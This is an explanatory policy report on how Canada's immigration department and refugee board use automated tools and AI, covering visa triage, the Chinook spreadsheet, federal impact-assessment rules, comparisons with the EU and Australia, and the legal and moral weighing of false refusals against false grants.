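The Ukrainian measure for people leaving the war went further, though it offered temporary entry and did not decide whether anyone was a refugee. An entry on the Open Government Portal describes automated processing of some temporary visa and work permit applications under the measure. IRCC staff wrote the rules, and the software could approve eligibility, record admissibility and make the final decision to grant an application.

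The department's list includes no tool for H&C applications, PRRAs or refugee claims. In 2022, IRCC denied media and academic claims that technology was making its H&C and PRRA decisions. There is therefore no known system for files B, C and D like the one that might approve file A.

The list cannot rule out every kind of software, because it leaves out tools such as the department's email sorter, and the CBSA has its own systems. Tao describes an unpublished CBSA assessment of a tool that would automate part of the security screening that people used to do. If the agency used it on refugee claimants, software could affect the files in C and D before an IRB member heard either claim.

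### Fraud checks, email and chatbots

The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool looks for misuse by using machine learning to find patterns among cases in which officers have confirmed a problem, such as a forged document. Staff use these patterns to choose incoming applications for further verification. IRCC began using the tool on study permit applications in January 2023.

A wrong match could mean more questions and a longer wait for an honest applicant. IRCC's February 2026 note describes a two-step process intended to stop officers from refusing people only because a system flagged them. The tool does not send its results directly to the officer deciding the application or automatically put red flags on files. Risk assessment units can examine the patterns first. The safeguard depends on what those units pass on, because an officer asked to do extra checks may still guess why.

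IRCC is also experimenting with software that detects signs of alteration in documents such as bank statements and academic records. In its artificial intelligence strategy, published in February 2026, IRCC says that people would investigate anything the software flagged. The software might confuse altered bank statements with badly scanned ones. Its value would depend on how often it did so, and the strategy gives no error rates.

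IRCC began using software to sort emails in 2020, starting with requests for exemptions from pandemic travel restrictions. It now uses the software in its Client Support Centre and more than 50 offices overseas. The software identifies what each sender is asking about and sorts the message into a category for staff. IRCC acknowledges that this is a "black-box" system, meaning even specialists cannot fully explain how it reaches a particular result, although they can measure how often it is right. The department says it does not use such systems to decide applications.

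IRCC sets a similar limit on generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Early in 2026 it gave employees an internal chatbot, IRCC Assistant, for writing, summarizing and analysis. In its February note, IRCC bars generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications" but mentions using it to create summaries, without specifying what they cover. Summarizing a policy paper would clearly comply with the rule, but summarizing the man's testimony in file C would help someone decide his claim.

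### Scale and time saved

According to IRCC's strategy, its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, a running total that draws on internal data, and its email system sorts about 4 million messages a year. The application total includes those that triage tools assessed and then passed to officers, so it is not a count of approvals by software.

The best-known measure of time saved comes from the China pilot. Laferrière and McPherson reported that a low-risk application took 6 minutes and 48 seconds before the new system, and a Tier 1 application took 52 seconds under it. That is 87 per cent faster, the figure IRCC still gave in 2022 for assessing the eligibility of non-complex files. At that rate, the department would save about 99 hours of work per thousand such applications.

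These are averages for two sets of files, and the presentation does not show that the sets were equally easy. A faster assessment also may not shorten the wait by much, because an application can spend months in a queue and only a few minutes in front of an officer. Saving six of those minutes helps mainly by freeing the officer for the next file, so the queue shortens only if enough officers remain to handle the files the software does not approve.

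The evidence that the tools shorten waits is weaker. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* found that IRCC had not monitored its automated eligibility tool, so the department did not know whether the tool reduced overall processing times. The department had also not checked for unintended differences in results between groups of applicants. In a statement about the audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2023) urged IRCC to make sure its tools were not contributing to such differences. Tao reads the audit as showing that in-Canada spousal applications with automatic approval finished only slightly sooner than those without it.

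IRCC spent about $15 million on advanced analytics over the five years to March 2022, mostly on salaries, equipment and software. That is modest for a system that handles applications from around the world, but the department would need better figures on waiting times to show what applicants gained from it.

### Chinook

Officers also use Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to process visitor visa, study permit and work permit applications from abroad. IRCC launched it in 2018 and extended it to all its offices in July 2019, according to Tao. While the triage system determines which applications need a full review, Chinook affects how an officer carries out that review.

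Before Chinook, officers opened each applicant's documents and recorded their decisions in the department's main database. Chinook copies information from the application forms into a spreadsheet, so an officer can view many applicants on one screen. According to an IRCC court affidavit that Meurrens Law summarizes, officers receive a set of applications through the tool and complete administrative steps for several at once. They can also create "risk indicators" and "local word flags" to find applications that may raise concerns or need priority.

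If an officer decides to refuse an applicant, Chinook can produce standard notes explaining the refusal, which the officer can edit. Officers who open the program see a warning that the spreadsheet does not replace reviewing documents, and an instruction to write an individual note if the standard wording does not match their reasons. Tao reports that IRCC deletes the spreadsheets daily and does not keep them in the applicant's record, although the final decision goes into the main database.

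Suppose the software does not approve file A and an officer opens it in Chinook. The woman's row might show that she is 63, retired and widowed, with a daughter in Calgary. Her five departures would help her only if the spreadsheet included them or the officer opened the full file. The officer would also have a standard note about weak family ties readily available. A careful officer could still notice the departures, and a hurried officer using the old database could miss them too, but the layout affects what is easiest to notice.

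IRCC describes Chinook as a clearer way to display information that officers already have. The department says the tool contains no artificial intelligence and does not make or recommend decisions. It repeated this in February 2026 and blamed media coverage for suggesting otherwise.

Tao disagrees in part, writing that Chinook uses AI to generate case annotations, or short notes about an applicant. IRCC lists annotations among the uses of its automated systems, but simple rules can produce such notes without AI. The public evidence does not establish whether Chinook uses AI this way, but Tao's broader objection does not depend on it. He argues that software changes decisions when it determines which details officers see together, which files they can handle in a batch and which ready-made reasons they can insert. Das and colleagues report similar concerns among immigration lawyers, who complained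 of generic refusals that seemed disconnected from the evidence applicants had sent.

IRCC does not consider an Algorithmic Impact Assessment mandatory for Chinook but offered to carry one out. Tao found that the department had not published it by August 2025, and the June 2026 list still described the assessment of its spreadsheet tool as "in progress". He also cites an internal record in which IRCC expressed some concern about early data suggesting a difference in outcomes.

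## What human-only can mean, and what the rules require

An officer who refuses a visitor visa using Chinook is a human decision-maker, even if software sorted the application, arranged the applicant's details on the screen and supplied the wording of the refusal. So is an IRB member who questions a claimant for three hours and writes the reasons alone. Anyone proposing a human-only rule for some decisions therefore has to say how much software it would exclude.

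### Eight degrees of involvement

The table sets out a scale of AI involvement, with hypothetical examples based on the man in file C, whose refugee claim rests mainly on his own testimony.

| Degree | What software might do with file C | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A person |
| Clerical work | Check that he has filled in every required field | A person |
| Search and translation | Find reports on his country; translate his brother's letter | A person |
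| Summary | Reduce his testimony to one page | A person |
| Triage | Mark the claim as simple or complex | A person |
| Recommendation | Advise the member to accept or reject the claim | A person |
| Automatic grant | Accept the claim | Software |
| Automatic refusal | Reject the claim | Software |

A human makes the decision in every row except the last two. If a rule banned only automatic refusals, the member could read a machine's summary of the man's testimony, see that the software recommended rejection, agree and sign. A rule that also banned machine summaries, triage and recommendations would make the member consider the testimony directly, though a machine might still have translated the brother's letter.

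The rows are ordered roughly by how much of the official's work the tool does, not by how much harm it could do. A mistranslated word could create a contradiction that causes the claim to fail, while marking the claim as complex by mistake might only delay it.

Some real systems also fall between two rows. IRCC counts a visitor visa as a human decision even when software has approved the visitor's eligibility, because an officer signs off on the whole application. But someone who thinks the hard part is judging whether the visitor will go home could reasonably call it an automatic approval with a security check added.

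A human-only rule must also specify which technology it covers. In its AI charter, IRCC promises that its AI systems "never run autonomously", yet software alone approves many electronic travel authorizations. These approvals are consistent with the promise only because IRCC treats the if-then rules behind them as ordinary automation and not as AI, though a traveller might not see much difference.

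### What the federal Directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, is the main federal rule on using software in decisions about individuals and businesses. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable and improve testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide from Button, a company that sells help with such projects.

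The Directive covers tools that only assist human decision-makers. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", whether it uses simple rules or machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system can be covered even when an officer makes the final decision. Its examples include triage by machine-defined criteria, a summary that helps an officer determine eligibility, and a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers. The Directive does not cover checking that a form is complete or routing emails to particular inboxes by keyword.

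The guide also leaves out software that applies a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age. If IRCC wrote a program to apply the one-year bar by comparing the date of a refugee claimant's first entry with the date of the claim, the Directive probably would not cover it, because comparing two dates takes no judgement, even though the result could deny the claimant a hearing before the IRB. The Directive would, however, cover a tool that summarized a tourist's travel history for a visa officer. Under the guide, coverage depends on whether software takes over some human judgement. The department considers the seriousness of the outcome only later, when it works out which safeguards a covered system needs.

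The Directive also exempts any system that a department developed or bought before April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified it since. Applying a system to a new group of people counts as a significant modification, so this exemption could not have covered IRCC's visitor visa tool once the department extended it worldwide. Chinook also predates April 2020. IRCC's view is that an assessment of Chinook is not mandatory, and the launch date may be the better argument for that view, because the guide lists presenting information from several sources to an officer as an example of a covered activity. Each major new feature would weaken the argument from the launch date.

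National security systems are also exempt, though the Government of Canada encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. The exemption might cover the CBSA's unpublished screening tool.

### Four impact levels

A department scores its own system with an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the system's impact level.

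| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person must take part at defined points and make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | As for Level III, and Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve the system |

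The line between Levels II and III was already in the 2023 version of the Directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for the latest amendments, kept that line and described the human role more fully. At the two lower levels, people would help check the system's quality and could override its decisions. At the two higher levels, they would also review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. Button, writing after the amendments, also says that human intervention becomes mandatory at Level III.

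The Directive does not keep AI out of decisions at any level, so it does not require human-only decisions in the IRB's sense. Even at Level IV, software could recommend rejecting the man in file C if Treasury Board had approved the system and a person reviewed the recommendation and made the final decision.

The rules on human involvement also treat grants and refusals the same way. At Level II, software may refuse someone without direct human involvement, as long as the department gives that person a meaningful explanation. IRCC's own assessment placed its visitor visa triage at Level II. The Directive therefore doesn't require an officer to make the final decision on file A, but IRCC chooses to have one.

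The scoring can also produce a lower level than the stakes suggest. One question about the type of decision carries at most 8 points, and the questions about its impact, including effects on rights and whether they are reversible, carry at most 52. A tool with the maximum on both would score 60 of 169 points, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. It would need roughly 26 more points from the questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the data to reach Level III. A tool for PRRAs would probably get many of those points, since it would use sensitive information about vulnerable people. But those points depend on the tool's features, so a simple tool that used little data would get fewer of them in the same kind of case.

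Safeguards can lower the level further. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, the assessment deducts 15 per cent from the system's risk score. Suppose a system has 92 risk points, or 54 per cent, which is Level III. The deduction leaves 78.2 points, or 46 per cent, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department may have earned the deduction by consulting people, checking its data and keeping a good audit trail. Those measures make mistakes less likely across thousands of files, but they don't ensure that a person reviews a particular applicant's file.

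The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the correct one. That seems wrong for a risk assessment, because a department that has never studied how a tool performs for people with disabilities, for example, should not score better than one that has studied this and found a problem. Departments must repeat the assessment before a system goes into use, and they should know more by then.

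### IRCC's no-refusal rule

IRCC sorts its uses of AI into three categories. "Everyday" uses are low-risk administrative tasks that IRCC regards as "not part of the decision-making process". "Program" uses are medium-risk and inform decision-makers by matching data, finding anomalies, making assessments and recommending options. "Experimental" uses would be high-risk, and IRCC does not currently intend to adopt them.

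The no-refusal rule appears in the program category, where IRCC says that its tools "do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications". On the scale of involvement, this cuts off automatic refusals and half of the row for recommendations. Software may still advise an officer to approve someone, and in some streams it may approve the person itself. (Whether that asymmetry makes sense as a policy is a separate question.)

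IRCC has not always drawn the line there. Molnar and Gill quote a 2017 *Toronto Star* report on a predictive system that the department had been developing since 2014. The system would weigh an application's merits against signs of fraud and "recommend whether an applicant should be accepted or refused". The current rule would not allow such a system to recommend refusal.

IRCC lists "triaging applications" and "creating summaries" in the everyday category, as work outside the decision. Under the federal guide, the Directive covers triage that uses machine-defined criteria and summaries that an officer uses to determine eligibility. The guide's position is more convincing, because an officer who reads one page instead of eighty has let someone or something else choose which facts to consider.

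In practice IRCC accepts that the Directive applies to its main triage tools, since it has published impact assessments for them. It may also have had more routine summaries in mind, since its example is a tool that would summarize access-to-information requests, which do not determine anyone's immigration status. Still, the everyday category could weaken IRCC's ban on using generative AI to support decisions on applications, because an official could read it to mean that summarizing an applicant's evidence does not support a decision. A PRRA officer could then work from a chatbot's summary of why someone fears torture, and the department could maintain that AI had played no part in the result. There is no evidence that this happens. IRCC could close the gap by stating in its internal guidelines on generative AI in processing applications that a summary of an applicant's evidence counts as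 decision support.

### The IRB's ban and its rules for parties

The IRB goes much further. It says its internal policies and directives "prohibit using AI when preparing and deciding cases". For a refugee claim, this excludes AI recommendations and summaries and, on a natural reading of "preparing", a member's use of AI for legal research. Staff may use AI in other work, with safeguards, and remain accountable for the quality and accuracy of what they produce.

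The word "preparing" also affects how the Board could use software to reduce its backlog. Software could save time by sorting the documents in a hearing file, picking out the disputed points or drafting a member's reasons. The present ban covers the last two, because picking out disputed points is part of preparing a case and drafting reasons is part of deciding one. Sorting documents by date is closer to clerical work, but it's still preparation in the everyday sense. To use AI for file preparation or drafting, the Board would have to loosen its ban or reclassify the work as non-adjudicative, much as IRCC has done with summaries. It could do either by changing internal policy.

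A separate set of rules covers people who appear before the Board. Chairperson Manon Brassard signed the IRB's *Practice notice* in July 2026, and it has applied in all four divisions since 7 September 2026. It makes parties and their lawyers responsible for the accuracy of anything they submit. They must check every legal citation against a reliable source, which does not include the AI summaries that some legal databases now offer.

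Parties may use AI to write legal arguments if they declare it and name the person who checked the text. They may not use it to write or materially change anyone's evidence. The man in file C could run a spellchecker over the account of his detention, but he could not use AI to draft the account, rewrite it more persuasively, or alter a photograph of his injuries.

The rules are harder to apply to translation. The man may use AI to help translate his brother's letter if he discloses it and a human translator signs the usual declaration, which must also mention the AI. But translation rewrites all of the evidence, and if the program turns a hesitant sentence into a confident one, it has changed the letter in a way the notice forbids. Neither the man nor the member may be able to tell, so catching the change depends on how carefully the translator compares the two versions.

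The notice applies to "parties", which should include the minister when the minister takes part in a case. A CBSA officer who used AI to write arguments against the man's claim would have to declare it, just as the man's lawyer would. A member who is forbidden to use AI may therefore still read AI-written text, but can at least see from the declaration where it came from. None of this applies to PRRAs.

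### The 2018 request and the call for a freeze

The disagreement over where automation should stop began when the government looked for software to use in the cases that now seem most sensitive. In April 2018, IRCC, the Department of Justice and the federal employment department published a request for information, a preliminary step in which the government asks companies what they could supply. Molnar and Gill found that the request named two specific uses, H&C applications and PRRAs.

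The proposed software was mainly for IRCC's litigation analysts and government lawyers and paralegals. It would have searched case law, summarized similar cases, predicted the government's chances in court and shown which factors most affected the prediction. It would not have decided who may stay, but the departments also wanted to explore whether officers could use it when assessing the merits of an application, before they finalized their decisions. That use would have gone beyond legal research and come close to recommending a decision.

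Such a tool would also have been little help with the officer's question, which was whether the family deserved relief. Suppose it had shown the officer in file B that courts had upheld nine in ten refusals of similar families. A lawyer could use that figure to decide whether to defend a refusal, but the officer could infer little from it, because a grant might have been reasonable too.

Molnar and Gill called for a freeze on new automated decision systems until existing ones complied with a binding government-wide standard. They counted triage, risk scores, flags and recommendations as automated decision-making, as well as final decisions, so the freeze would have covered far more than automatic refusals. They did not ask for a permanent ban on AI in H&C or refugee cases. They wanted the government to develop a public method for determining which kinds of decisions were suitable for experiments,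 and they wanted an independent body to oversee the systems.

The Directive met part of that demand a few months later. It binds departments and covers systems that assist human decision-makers as well as those that replace them. But its impact levels only determine which safeguards a system needs, and departments score their own systems. Canada still has no rule that sets out in advance which types of immigration decisions are unsuitable for AI.

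### Who wants which cut-off

IRCC would not let automated tools refuse applications or recommend refusal. The IRB draws the line earlier and does not use AI to prepare cases. It is harder to say where critics and supporters outside government would draw the line, because many of them are arguing about other questions.

Lawyers have pressed IRCC on how it treats people whom its software does not help. The Canadian Bar Association, in a document on IRCC's automation, cited the Auditor General's recommendation that the department review the differences in processing times that its tools cause and move more resources to complex cases that staff process manually. Tao, who practises immigration law, looks to procedural protections in the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act*. The immigration lawyers' association that complained about refusals for weak family ties was objecting to decisions by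 officers, and automatic approval might have helped some of its clients. A lawyer could support all these criticisms and still accept software that speeds up approvals.

People can support wider automation without wanting to automate hard cases. Button, which has a commercial interest in the subject, recommends that governments start with high-volume, simple tasks, such as checking whether an application is complete, and avoid high-stakes decisions at first. Molnar and Gill concede that people sometimes have good reason to want more algorithms. They quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie on human procedures that are "discriminatory, nepotistic, and fraught with error", and they did not want their scepticism about AI to be taken as approval of the system as it stood.

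So the practical dispute is mostly about the middle of the scale. Hardly anyone objects to a program that detects a missing signature, and IRCC itself rules out automatic refusals. The department and its tribunal differ on summaries, triage and recommendations, and a person signs the decision in all three.

### The European Union and Australia

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI in migration as "high-risk". One category is systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing whether evidence is reliable. A tool that advised a member on the credibility of the man in file C would clearly belong to this category. Like the Canadian Directive, the Act does not exempt a system just because it only assists the decision-maker.

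High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers and users have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the people who oversee them must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU's older data protection law already required that human participation in an automated decision be meaningful, so having a clerk approve whatever the screen shows would not be enough.

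The argument over summaries could also arise under the Act, because a system on the high-risk list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. A developer might call a summary of an asylum interview preparatory, and a claimant's lawyer would reply that omitting one sentence can change the result. The duties for systems on this list were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, under amendments described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

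Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under designated parts of migration law, and the law treats those decisions as the minister's own. The section does not limit this power to approvals. If a program malfunctions, section 495B lets the minister substitute a decision that is more favourable to the applicant, but someone refused by a working program would need another remedy.

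Canada's statute is closer to Australia's than IRCC's policy might suggest. Section 186.1 of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* expressly allows automated systems to be used in making decisions and does not limit their use to approvals. The officer's role in refusals therefore depends largely on a promise that IRCC could withdraw without Parliament amending that section.

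## What a wrong decision costs

IRCC lets software approve some applicants but does not let it refuse anyone. That makes sense if refusing someone who meets the legal test does more harm than accepting someone who does not, which is easy to believe about a refugee claim and less obvious about a two-week visit. The relative harm of these two errors matters when humans decide too, because it affects how sure an official should be before refusing an application.

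### Who pays for each mistake

| Mistake | Who bears most of the harm | How grave it can be | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa, false refusal | The visitor and relatives in Canada | A missed visit | Usually, with a new application, unless the occasion has passed |
| Visitor visa, false grant | The public | An overstay, perhaps with unauthorized work | Often, by removing the person |
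| H&C application, wrong refusal | The family, especially the children | Loss of home, school and work | Partly, if the family has not yet left |
| H&C application, wrong grant | The public, and people who followed the rules | An undeserved exemption | Seldom, unless the applicant lied |
| Refugee claim, false refusal | The claimant | Torture or death | No, once the harm has happened |
| Refugee claim, false grant | The public, and later claimants | Protection for someone who did not need it | Sometimes, if officials discover a lie |

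If an officer wrongly refuses the woman in file A, she loses her fee and her visit. She can apply again and draw more attention to her five departures, but that won't help if she wanted to be in Calgary for a funeral. If the officer wrongly approves someone who plans to stay, the CBSA may have to find and remove that person. Neither mistake is trivial, and it is hard to say that either is many times worse.

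"False" is a poor description of either decision in file B, because the officer may lawfully give the family either answer. The officer can still make a mistake by overlooking the school reports or treating a guideline as a test, and the 14-year-old would then lose a large part of her education. An overly generous decision harms other people less visibly. For example, someone who left Canada when their permit expired may reasonably feel foolish for having obeyed the rules.

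In file C, a false refusal could send the man back to the police who beat him, and if he died in their custody, the error could not be reversed. If he invented the beating and the IRB believes him, Canada gives lasting protection to someone who did not need it and may pay for services he uses. If someone later discovers the lie, the minister can ask the IRB to cancel his refugee status for misrepresentation.

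False grants can also damage trust in the refugee system. Rehaag cites a 2024 survey by the Environics Institute in which 43 per cent of respondents agreed that "many people claiming to be refugees are not real refugees", up seven points in a year. The survey measures public belief, not the number of false grants. But a government that thinks voters have lost confidence in the system may close it to people who would have qualified, so false claims can end up harming genuine refugees.

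### The cost of waiting

A correct decision can still come too late to do much good. Claimants who will eventually win may spend years unable to plan their lives or bring a spouse and children to safety. The Canadian Council for Refugees' *Bill C-12* (2025), a submission opposing the bill, argues that late claimants from countries such as Haiti, Afghanistan and Venezuela could remain in Canada for years without status, a decision or a date by which to expect one. Canada has suspended most removals to these countries, and a pre-removal risk assessment (PRRA) becomes available only when officials are ready to remove someone.

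Delay also helps people with weak claims, who gain time in Canada while they wait. Both facts are reasons to decide claims quickly. The immigration minister told senators that diverting late claimants to PRRAs could be "better for the applicants", because officers can approve clear cases on paper without a long wait for a hearing. A PRRA might be better for someone with evidence as strong as the claimant's in file D, but it would not help the man in file C, whose documents settle very little.

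Faster decisions may also shift delays to the courts. Simon Wallace, whose study of more than 180,000 Federal Court proceedings Rehaag discusses, expects paper decisions to produce more mistakes and more litigation. Within three months of Bill C-12 becoming law, the court had received 270 applications and 39 constitutional challenges connected with it. It is too early to know how often the people contesting the new process are right.

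Whether extra care is worth the delay depends on the immigration stream. If an additional interview delays 1,000 applicants by a month each and prevents five false refusals, applicants wait a combined 200 extra months for each false refusal prevented. That delay seems justified when a false refusal could expose someone to torture, but not when it would only make them miss a holiday.

### How sure an official should be

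Both kinds of mistake can go into one calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant qualifies, *R* the harm from a false refusal and *G* the harm from a false grant. Refusing is a mistake only if the applicant qualifies, so the expected harm of refusing is *p* × *R*. The expected harm of granting is (1 − *p*) × *G*.

An official who wants to do the least expected harm should refuse only when

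*pR* < (1 − *p*)*G*.

Adding *pG* to both sides gives *p*(*R* + *G*) < *G*, and dividing by *R* + *G* gives the threshold:

***p* < *G* / (*R* + *G*)**.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *R* = *G* and the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false refusal is nine times as bad, *R* = 9*G* and the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

If 100 claimants each have a 30 per cent chance of qualifying, refusing them all produces about 30 false refusals, and accepting them all produces about 70 false grants. If both mistakes are equally harmful, refusing everyone does less harm, at 30 units against 70. If a false refusal is nine times as harmful as a false grant, refusing everyone does 270 units of harm and accepting everyone still does 70, so accepting them is better even though the evidence about them hasn't changed.

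IRCC's 99 per cent threshold determines which visitor applicants are approved automatically and which go to an officer, whereas the formula compares only a grant with a refusal. The formula also leaves out the option of asking for more evidence, and its result is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. File B raises a deeper problem, because there is no hidden fact about whether the family "qualifies" for *p* to measure.

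No model can derive *R* and *G* from data. Hilary Evans Cameron, Avi Goldfarb and Leah Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, use the example of a forecast with a 70 per cent chance of rain. Whether someone should carry an umbrella still depends on how much they mind carrying it and how much they mind getting wet. For an automated decision, somebody has to make the equivalent judgement in advance.

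A researcher could study thousands of old refusals and estimate the ratio that officials seemed to be applying, but the estimate would not show whether they should have applied it. A developer cannot stay neutral by ignoring *R* and *G*, since a program that refuses everyone below 50 per cent has set them equal. Choosing those values is a moral and legal decision, and Parliament, the courts or a minister should be able to explain it.

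### The standard of proof for refugees

In *Adjei* (1989), the Federal Court of Appeal held that a refugee claimant needs to show only a reasonable chance of persecution, which means more than a minimal possibility and can be less than 50 per cent. This standard applies to persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion. In *Li* (2005), the same court held that people who rely instead on a risk of torture, death or cruel treatment must show that the danger is more likely than not.

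The reasonable-chance standard resembles the formula's 10 per cent threshold, but it sets how much danger makes someone a refugee, while the threshold sets how confident the member must be that the claimant is one. Canadian members generally decide disputed past events on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant can fail to meet the 50 per cent standard on the facts before the lower standard for future danger can help.

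Suppose the member in file C thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the man is telling the truth. If he is, he has a 60 per cent chance of persecution on return, and if he is not, he has none. A member who first decides whether his story is true will find it unproven and reject him. But his overall chance of persecution is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, which is well above a minimal possibility. Evans Cameron has proposed merging the two steps into a single assessment of risk, under which the man's claim would probably succeed.

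### Which mistake refugee law should prefer

Evans Cameron represented refugee claimants for ten years before becoming a legal scholar, and she argues that refugee law should openly prefer false grants to false refusals. Her conference keynote, *Toward 'fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments* (2019), starts from the claim that no fact-finder is neutral. The law has to set how certain a decision-maker must be, which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, and what the decision-maker may presume. Each of these choices makes one kind of mistake more likely and the other less likely.

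Her next premises come from the Refugee Convention, which forbids states to return refugees to persecution. A person becomes a refugee by meeting the Convention's definition, whether or not an official recognizes it. A criminal court that convicts an innocent person makes that person legally guilty until another court overturns the conviction, but a person whom a tribunal wrongly rejects is still a refugee. If Canada then removes that person, it breaks its promise under the Convention.

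No state can promise never to make a mistake. Evans Cameron concludes that the ban on return makes sense only as an instruction to design fact-finding so that it resolves doubt in the claimant's favour. Under that approach, a member would accept the claimant's evidence unless convinced that the claimant was lying.

Evans Cameron compares this with Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Taken literally, the maxim treats one error as ten times worse than the other, which would put the threshold for accepting a claim at 1/11, or about 9 per cent. She declines to choose a number for refugees, because arguments over the ratio have distracted people from the principle. She says only that accepting the wrong person is "much better" than rejecting the wrong one, which puts the threshold well below 50 per cent.

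A government could challenge the step from the Convention to her rule by arguing that its duty is to take reasonable care and use a fair procedure, which may weigh both mistakes equally. The comparison with criminal law is also imperfect, because a grant of refugee status gives a person something new, while an acquittal leaves them where they were. And if a generous rule attracted many more false claims, false grants would rise and trust might fall. These objections are reasons to count *G* properly, but they do not make it equal to the harm of returning someone to torture.

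*The Wrong Mistake*, a chapter of Evans Cameron's 2018 book, collects Federal Court judgments in which judges call the consequences of false refusals "grave", "dire" and, in one case, "terrifying". But *The Battle for the Wrong Mistake* (Evans Cameron, 2019) finds one line of Canadian authority that resolves doubt for claimants and another that resolves it against them. Evans Cameron argues that political campaigns can change which mistake seems more frightening, and gives former immigration minister Jason Kenney's reforms as an example. If the law leaves members to choose which mistake to avoid, the outcome for the man in file C could depend on whether the member hearing his claim worries about torture or about fraud.

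The choice probably affects many claims. About 85 per cent of the hundreds of refusals that Evans Cameron analysed included a finding against the claimant's credibility. Credibility was the only live issue in about three-quarters of those, or roughly 64 per cent of all the refusals. She also points to hundreds of experiments in which people judging strangers by their demeanour did only slightly better than chance. Members may do better than that because they have documents and can ask questions. Still, a member who admits that the evidence is weak will often end up between 10 and 50 per cent, where the preference decides the case.

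The rule for resolving doubt would also determine whether AI helped or harmed claimants. Evans Cameron and colleagues suggest that a good predictive tool would show members how uncertain their conclusions are. Members made less confident by the tool would reject more claimants under rules that resolve doubt against them, but accept more under Evans Cameron's rule, which resolves doubt in their favour. The argument is a thought experiment about ideal conditions, and no one has tested such a tool on Canadian refugee claims.

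### Late claims and overturned refusals

Rehaag's October 2026 study followed late claims through appeal and judicial review, and it offers some evidence about where refusals go wrong. Of its 28,852 decisions, 14,156 came from the RAD, 7,571 from the Federal Court and 6,198 from the IRB's published first-instance decisions. The other 927 were first-instance grants that researchers had obtained through access-to-information requests.

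Rehaag used Qwen3.5, a large language model that anyone can download, to record whether each claim came more than a year after first entry, what it was based on and whether it succeeded. He first compared its answers on 600 randomly chosen decisions with those of Claude Fable 5, a stronger commercial model. The answers matched on timing in 91 per cent of the relevant decisions, on the basis of the claim in 96 per cent and on the outcome in all but one. Qwen flagged 37 of the 46 claims that Claude classified as late, which suggests that the study undercounts late claims.

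Rehaag then read 100 other decisions himself and judged 292 of the model's 293 answers defensible. Only eight of the claims in those decisions were late, so he checked another 25 that the model had marked late and disagreed with one. The check is useful but has clear weaknesses: he was the only reviewer, he knew the expected result, and he asked whether each answer was reasonable, which is a lower standard than whether it was correct.

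The model classified 2,455 claims as late, 18,597 as timely and 7,800 as unclear, so the figure of one in nine excludes the unclear claims. About 42 per cent of late claims involved gender, sexual orientation or gender identity, compared with 31 per cent of timely ones. The success rates on review in the table mostly reflect refusals that the RAD or the court set aside, but they also include failed challenges by the minister.

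| Level and timing | Gender, sexual orientation or gender identity | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|
| RAD, late claims | 28% | 19% |
| RAD, timely claims | 31% | 25% |
| Federal Court, late claims | 38% | 27% |
| Federal Court, timely claims | 36% | 35% |

Late claims on grounds other than gender or sexuality did worse than timely ones, which fits the government's case for the bar, but late claims about gender or sexuality did about as well as timely claims of the same kind. The exception was late claims about sexual orientation or gender identity, which succeeded at the RAD 27 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for timely ones. The RAD still decided 282 late claims in the claimant's favour, and the Federal Court decided 187. Late claimants can no longer appeal to the RAD, and Canada may remove them before the court rules.

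These percentages do not measure how often people are wrongly refused. Someone who wins in court can be refused again, and a rejected appeal does not prove that the original member was right. The sample is far from random. Published first-instance decisions are mostly refusals, the 927 added ones are all grants, and the published court cases are ones a judge had allowed to proceed. Rehaag did not control for country, lawyer or decision-maker, and he had no published PRRA decisions to compare.

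### Acceptance rates in PRRAs and at the IRB

The nearest available comparison is from the Canadian Council for Refugees, which reports an acceptance rate of 33 per cent for PRRAs and a five-year average of 63 per cent at the IRB. The council argues that this gap adds to concern about fairness because IRB members have more independence, training and research support than PRRA officers.

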